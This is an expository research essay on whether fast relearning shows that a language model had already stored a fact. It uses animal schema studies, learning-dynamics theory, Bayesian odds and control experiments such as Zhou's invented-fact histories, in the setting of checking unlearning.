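Suppose a model can't name the native language or the date of birth of a Brazilian footballer called Caio Brandão. After two updates on each fact, it correctly answers "Portuguese" and "14 March 1991". Nearly all the Brazilians in its training data speak Portuguese, so it could have learned the first answer that quickly even if it had never stored his language. Nothing else in its training data points to his birth date, so learning the date equally fast is much better evidence that the model had already stored it.

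### New facts that fit old knowledge

Psychologists call an organised body of knowledge a schema, and they have studied how schemas speed up learning in animals whose history they control. In a 2007 experiment by Tse and colleagues, which Hwu and Krichmar (2020) describe, rats learned where to find different foods among wells in an arena. *Spacing Repetitions Over Long Timescales*, a review of memory research, gives more detail. A flavoured pellet in the start box signalled that one particular well held food of the same flavour. The rats took several weeks to learn six such pairs of flavour and well. When the experimenters then added two wells with new flavours, the rats learned the new pairs in a single trial. Within 48 hours, these memories no longer depended on the hippocampus, a brain area that new associations normally rely on for several weeks.

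The rats had never encountered the two new pairs, so savings cannot explain how quickly they learned them. An observer who saw only that trial could easily have concluded that the rats remembered the wells from an earlier visit.

According to *Motor cortical areas facilitate schema-mediated integration of new motor information into memory*, the rats quickly consolidated new associations only when they were compatible with the old ones. People also tend to remember pairs of objects and scenes, or faces and locations, better when the pairs fit what they already know. But studies don't always find this advantage, and it may vary with the type of memory, the retrieval cue and the time since learning (van Kesteren, Rijpkema and colleagues, 2013, *Consolidation Differentially Modulates Schema Effects on Memory for Items and Associations*).

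The rat results did not fit easily with the theory of complementary learning systems, which holds that the hippocampus learns quickly, while the neocortex learns slowly by mixing new items with old ones, which protects what it already knows. *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems* (McClelland, 2013) extended the theory to include fast neocortical learning of information that fits a schema. Later, *Integration of new information in memory* (McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen, 2020) used artificial neural networks to work out when this happens. A network can quickly learn a new item's position along dimensions it already uses to tell items apart, without practising the old items. If the new item needs a dimension of its own, the network has to learn that dimension gradually, with old items mixed in.

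Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived how the time to learn something depends on how widely items share it. They studied a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps, which learns the properties of items such as a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The correlations between items and properties break down into modes, each linking a group of items to a group of properties. One mode separates animals from plants, another birds from fish, and a third flowers from trees. The strength of a mode, s, measures how much of the training data it explains. A network that starts with almost no knowledge learns a mode in a time of about

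t = (τ / s) × ln(s / ε)

where ε is the small strength that the mode has at the start and τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. If ε is 0.001, a mode of strength 3 takes 2.7τ and a mode of strength 1 takes 6.9τ. The animal-plant mode explains more of the data than the finer distinctions, so the network learns it first. Depth causes this ordering. In a network without a hidden layer, all modes approach their final strength at the same rate.

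Saxe and colleagues analysed learning from scratch in a very simple network, but a nonlinear network in an earlier simulation learned in the same order, separating animals from plants first and individual items last. A pretrained language model has already learned the strong modes. The theory suggests that the model can get the footballer Brandão's language right just by placing him among the Brazilians, whereas he shares his birth date with hardly anyone.

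There is some evidence that language models answer questions correctly about facts their training text never stated. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models with 170 to 430 million weights on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each fact in a multiple-choice test, they counted the sentences that mention both the subject and the answer. They then fitted a curve to the results:

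probability of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

Here x is the number of sentences that contain the fact, and α measures how efficiently a model learns. For the best model, with an α of 0.12, the curve gives 49% for a fact found in 100 sentences. For a fact that appears in no sentences, it gives 12% for every model.

Christoph and colleagues suggest that other facts may have helped the models make educated guesses. Their crude count may also have missed some statements, for example when the subject appears in one sentence and the answer in the next. Some correct multiple-choice answers are also lucky guesses. So the 12% is best read as a rough upper limit on how often these models worked out an answer they had not been trained on.

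Some relations are easier to guess than others. Only 7% of Gekhman and colleagues' questions about the language of a work were Unknown to the model, perhaps because few languages are common and a work's title often reveals its language.

### From speed to odds

Bayes' rule shows how much the result of a relearning test should change an experimenter's mind. It works with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

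odds after the test = odds before the test × P(fast if stored) / P(fast if not stored)

The experimenter first defines "fast", for example as a correct answer within five updates. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a 50% chance of storing each of the two facts about Brandão. If a fact is stored, the model has an 80% chance of learning it fast. That probability is below 100% because later training may have strongly suppressed the fact.

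A fast result has a probability of 0.8 if the model stores the birth date and only 0.05 if it does not. It is therefore 16 times as likely if the date is stored, and it raises the chance of storage from 50% to 94%. A model that does not store the native language might still learn it fast with a probability of 0.7. A fast result is then only about 1.14 times as likely (0.8 / 0.7) if the language is stored, and it raises the chance of storage from 50% to 53%.

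Slow learning is evidence against storage, and it is again stronger evidence for the birth date than for the language. The ratio for the birth date is 0.2 / 0.95, which lowers a 50% chance that the model stores the fact to 17%. The ratio for the language is 0.2 / 0.3, which lowers the same chance only to 40%.

The starting odds that a fact is stored also matter, and they vary greatly between models. As a rough guide, Calderon and colleagues found that about 75% of the facts GPT-5 failed to recall even with thinking were encoded, compared with about 13% for the smallest Gemma 3 model. The table applies the two ratios to these starting points.

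| Starting point | Chance of storage before the test | After fast learning of the birth date | After fast learning of the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 50% | 94% | 53% |
| GPT-5's share | 75% | 98% | 77% |
| Smallest Gemma 3 model's share | 13% | 71% | 15% |

These figures assume that all models learn new facts equally fast, which is unlikely. They do show that, in any model, a fast result on a guessable fact leaves the experimenter's estimate almost entirely dependent on the starting odds. For an unlearned model, the experimenter can often justify high starting odds because the model stated the fact correctly before unlearning. The remaining question is whether unlearning erased it.

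An experimenter has to measure how often the model quickly learns facts it never stored, and this takes many control facts, which are facts the model can't have stored. Suppose the experimenter teaches the model 20 control facts and it learns none of them quickly. The true rate could still be as high as 14%, since a model with that rate would learn none of the 20 quickly about 5% of the time. At 14%, the chance that the model stored the birth date is 85% rather than 94%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than 5%, the experimenter needs 59 control facts, none of them learned quickly.

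The control facts also have to be as guessable as the fact under test. An experimenter who measured the rate of fast learning on random birth dates and then applied it to native languages would use 0.05 instead of 0.7, and would conclude that the fact was 94% likely to be stored when the evidence supports 53%.

### Familiar answers, popular subjects and question formats

A model can also learn a new fact quickly because it already gives the answer a relatively high probability for any subject. If it gives a common word like "journalist" a probability of 5% before training, the loss on that word is 3.0 and must fall by 2.3 for the probability to reach 50%. If the answer is a rare name with a probability of one in 100,000, the loss is 11.5 and must fall by 10.8. At the same reduction per update, the rare name takes almost five times as many updates. The common word's head start isn't evidence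 of a stored binding, because the model would have it for any person. Zhou's log-odds measure excludes this head start, but counting the steps to the first correct answer does not.

Popular subjects are harder to control for, because popularity raises both the chance that a model has stored a fact and the speed at which it learns a new one. In the ontology study, the model learned codes faster for terms that experts had annotated with more diseases. Text also mentions popular subjects more often, which makes storage more likely. Adjusting for popularity statistically will therefore remove part of the difference that storage makes. Comparing two answers for the same subject is cleaner.

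Learning the answer format can raise or lower the measured savings. Suppose a model needs five updates to learn the format, and then two to relearn an old fact or eight to learn a new one. If the experimenter teaches each fact to a fresh copy, the totals are 7 and 13, and savings fall from 75% to 46%. If the model has practised the format before relearning the old fact but not before learning the new one, the totals are 2 and 13, and savings rise to 85%. Giving both copies the same format practice beforehand avoids both errors.

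### What each control rules out

A control fact shares some features with the fact under test but not its stored binding. If the model learns both equally fast, the shared features are enough to explain how quickly it learns the fact under test.

| Control | What the experimenter teaches | Explanations it can rule out | Explanations it can leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched false answer | The same subject with a wrong answer of the same type | A popular subject, the question format, the length of the answer | The true answer may be easier to guess |
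| Shuffled pairs | Real subjects with one another's answers | The same, and the frequency of the answers | Clues that link a subject to its own answer |
| Never-exposed model | The same fact, in a model trained without it | All of these, and inference from related knowledge | Other differences between the two models |
| Random facts | Invented pairs that nothing predicts | That the model learns any fact this fast | Everything that makes real facts easier |

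A matched false answer is easy to find for Brandão's birth date. The experimenter trains one copy of the model on the true date, 14 March 1991, and another on a false one, such as 9 May 1990. If the model has stored nothing about his date of birth, it should learn both about equally fast. His native language has no matched false answer, because no other language is as plausible for a Brazilian as Portuguese. A model would learn "Portuguese" faster than "Hungarian" whether it had stored his native language or only general information about Brazilians.

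Shuffling works on many facts at once. For example, an experimenter can give each of 500 footballers another player's birth date. The shuffled set keeps the same players, dates and wording, much like the re-paired numbers and nouns in Groninger and Groninger's memory experiment. But if the model stores when a player was active, it may assign a low probability to a date from the wrong generation and learn it more slowly. Shuffling only among players who started their careers at about the same time removes that clue. A similar restriction fails for native languages, because shuffling only among Brazilians gives nearly every player "Portuguese" again.

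A model never exposed to the fact gives the most complete comparison, since it can have the same related knowledge. Lee and colleagues trained one that had not seen Korean, and Siddiqui and colleagues trained one that had not seen unusual aeroplane pictures, but their networks were small. For a fact about a recent event, an experimenter could easily approximate such a model with an older one from the same family, whose training data ended before the event. The older model will also differ in its other training data and perhaps its size, so it may learn everything at a different speed. The experimenter could measure that difference in speed by teaching both models some unrelated new facts.

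Random facts are the easiest control to make, and Deeb and Roger used random birthdays. Gekhman and colleagues considered using invented facts as their new knowledge but decided against it, because invented facts may behave differently from real ones. Invented answers about invented subjects represent only a small part of what a model learns in fine-tuning, since most new facts concern subjects already in its training data. A model may know of Barack Obama, for example, without knowing where he was born. Pairing a real subject with an invented answer causes a different problem, because if the model already stores that Obama was born in Honolulu, training it to say "London" changes an old fact instead of adding a new one. Gekhman and colleagues therefore used real facts from their Unknown category, and accepted that the model might know a few of them.

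Both objections apply to relearning tests. If the control subject is new to the model, that alone may make the control fact slower to learn, and the savings on the real fact will look too large. If the control is instead a false answer about a real subject, a stored true answer will interfere with learning it. This second effect does less harm because it arises only when the model stores something about the answer. It exaggerates the savings on a stored fact but should not create savings on a fact that was never stored. An exception would be a model that already assigns high probability to a third, wrong answer, which would slow learning of the true answer as well.

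### One binding with three histories

Zhou combined several of these controls by giving a model different histories with the same facts. He invented 576 facts from six relations, each with eight possible answers. For example, the element of the invented entity Myrorak is "zoridium". He left out every candidate fact for which the Qwen2.5 model already ranked the chosen answer first. These were 12.6% of the candidates, almost exactly the 12.5% expected by chance, so the invented names seem to give no clue to the answers.

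He then trained copies of the model until they had learned the statements for one of three histories:

| History | Example statements | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | "Myrorak's element is zoridium"; "Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha" | The correct binding |
| Control | "Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha"; "Dalooq's element is zoridium" | The subject and the answer, but not together |
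| Wrong | "Myrorak's element is queltrium"; "Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha" | A false answer to the same question |

The control history makes the subject and the answer equally familiar, so familiarity with either can't explain faster relearning. The wrong history tests whether practice in answering a question about Myrorak's element is enough to speed up relearning. Each fact had a different history in different copies, so an easy fact made all the groups look faster, not just one. Zhou ended this stage only when all the copies passed checks at the same point, such as answering at least 90% of their trained questions correctly. Without this rule, a group might have relearned faster because its training had been more effective.

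Next, all copies trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, without repeating the old ones. Recall of the learned facts dropped sharply and then partly recovered, as in Palit and colleagues' experiments. The main relearning test started after 100 steps of this stream, when recall was close to its lowest. At that point, the model had only partly forgotten the learned facts. The odds it gave to the right answer were still about 1.5 times as high for learned facts as for control facts.

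Over the first 16 updates of relearning, the log-odds of the right answer rose by an average of 0.177 more for learned facts than for control facts, which means training multiplied the odds by a factor about 19% larger. The difference was clearly above zero in all three training runs. A second experiment that included the wrong history found nearly the same difference between learned and control facts, 0.170, but it was clearly above zero in only two of three runs. The difference between the wrong history and the control was −0.002, so practice on the question gave no detectable advantage, and the savings seem to come from the link between Myrorak and zoridium.

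Zhou points out a weakness in that last comparison. A copy that has learned "queltrium" may be slower to learn "zoridium", and this interference could cancel a real benefit from practice with the question. He found signs of interference, since facts with the wrong history took slightly longer to relearn than control facts. Training a copy on the question without teaching it one particular answer would separate the two effects, but nobody has done this yet.

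The learned facts also started from higher odds than the control facts, and this initial gap was larger than the savings. To adjust for it, Zhou estimated the savings for facts with no visible advantage at the start and, separately, compared learned and control facts that started at similar levels. Both methods gave positive savings in all three runs, but both may extrapolate beyond the facts he observed.

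The results along the stream support him. Between steps 50 and 250, the savings stayed between 0.18 and 0.21, while the gap in starting odds varied about threefold on the log scale. At the start of the stream, the score was −4.89 because the model still knew the learned facts and had almost nothing left to gain. A rise in log-odds can therefore measure savings only after the model has forgotten a good deal.

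Zhou originally planned to compare facts on which the learned and control copies behaved almost identically, since these would have been closer to truly dormant facts. He required the copies' answer probabilities to differ by no more than 0.03 on a distance measure, but they never came that close. He later found that even copies with the same history differed by 0.04 if they had trained with different random seeds, so the limit was impossible to meet. Heavier training on wrong answers almost closed the gap in odds, but only by ruining the model. His experiment shows savings for half-forgotten facts and leaves open whether they extend to facts that have disappeared from the outputs.

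The savings in updates were small. The model needed about 0.7 fewer updates to reach a probability of 90% on a learned fact than on a control fact. It typically needed 3.7 to 4.0 updates per fact on a separate set of 192 invented facts that it had never seen. Zhou divides the first figure by the second and reports savings of about 18%. This differs slightly from the usual savings score, because the saved updates come from the comparison with control facts and the baseline comes from the unseen facts. The margin of error for the 18% figure included zero in one of the three runs.

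If a model learns any new fact in four updates, it can't learn an old one much faster. Zhou reports averages and medians, not the two probabilities that the odds calculation needs, but a difference of less than one update is unlikely to show whether a single fact was stored. He detected this difference by comparing each of 192 facts with itself under different histories, which nobody can do for a fact from ordinary pretraining. A lower learning rate might widen the gap in updates, and he notes that the percentage would change with the training method. His results come from one small model, three random seeds and invented facts.

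### Reciting a fact and using it

If relearning speed can't distinguish a revived fact from a newly taught one, testing how the model can use the fact afterwards might. Pretraining may have included the fact in many wordings and alongside related facts, whereas a relearning test presents it in one or two sentences. The model might therefore be able to use a revived fact to answer new kinds of question, but only be able to recite a newly taught one. This is an inference from studies of newly taught facts, and no published experiment appears to have compared the two directly.

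O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The training either repeated the same statement in two formats or used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. The researchers then asked new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A strict grader accepted only the right conclusion, that the vessel would melt. A lenient grader also accepted answers that stated the fact but missed the conclusion.

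With repeated statements, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones, so the models could often recite a fact they failed to apply. With varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Eight times as much training on the repeated statement did not consistently improve answers to questions that required using the fact. Training on 24 different ways of asking for the fact and restating it narrowed the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points, even though none of the examples applied the fact.

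Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, found a larger gap on questions that combine two facts. They taught models with 1 to 8 billion weights real biomedical and academic facts, few of which the models already knew, and the models memorised 97 to almost 100% of them. In one example, a model learned which gene is expressed in the embryo and which drug targets that gene, and the researchers then asked it which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo. The models answered only 5 to 18% of such questions correctly.

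On questions that asked for the one answer that two facts had in common, they scored 77 to 98%. The model had already practised giving that answer, so it can easily answer this kind of question about a newly taught fact. Chained questions would be a better test of whether a fact is new.

The low scores on chained questions did not mean that the information was missing. When Dai and colleagues copied the model's internal state for the subject of the question from one layer to another, using the most effective pair of layers, accuracy on chained questions rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2, even though copying adds no new information. They conclude that fine-tuning stores new facts in layers where the model can recite them but the computation that combines facts does not reach them. Once the model recites a fact correctly, the loss is close to zero, so further training changes little.

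An experimenter could use this difference after a relearning test. The experimenter would teach the model Brandão's birth date with a single repeated sentence, then ask how old he was when Brazil won the World Cup in June 2002. The answer, 11, does not appear in the training sentence. The experimenter would ask similar questions about newly taught birth dates and about ones the model has always stated correctly. If the model handled Brandão's date like the ones it always knew, and did poorly on the new ones, it probably stored his date before the test. The training has to stay narrow, because varied examples would also let the model use a new fact to answer such questions.

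A model may have stored a fact from pretraining only as a phrase it can complete, particularly if the fact was rare. Even a revived fact would then fail the new questions, which would spoil the comparison. Calderon and colleagues found that models could not give some of their encoded facts in reverse, which suggests that this happens. The comparison also doesn't help with facts that can be guessed. A model that has stored only that Brandão is Brazilian can infer that he would understand most of a Portuguese newspaper, whether or not it ever stored his native language.

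How long the fact lasts is unlikely to show whether the model had already stored it. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact, then ten others, and tested the first again. Teaching the later facts with varied examples instead of repeated statements raised accuracy on the first fact by 37.6 points. Changing how they taught the first fact made no clear difference. If revived facts behave similarly, how long they last will mostly depend on what the model learns afterwards.

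The same study offers material for a direct test. After the models were taught 20 facts one after another with repeated statements, they failed every question about some of the earlier facts, and most of their wrong answers contained material from later ones. In these 54 cases, the original statement was still more probable than before training, keeping a median of 69% of its initial increase on a log scale. O'Neill and colleagues say this does not show that the facts are recoverable. An experimenter could retrain the models on each of these facts and on matched new ones, then compare both the speed of learning and the answers to questions that require using the fact. Facts first taught with varied examples would make a better test, since the models could apply them before forgetting them. Only three of those met the same standard of complete failure, so the experimenter would have to teach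 many more and make the models fail on them.
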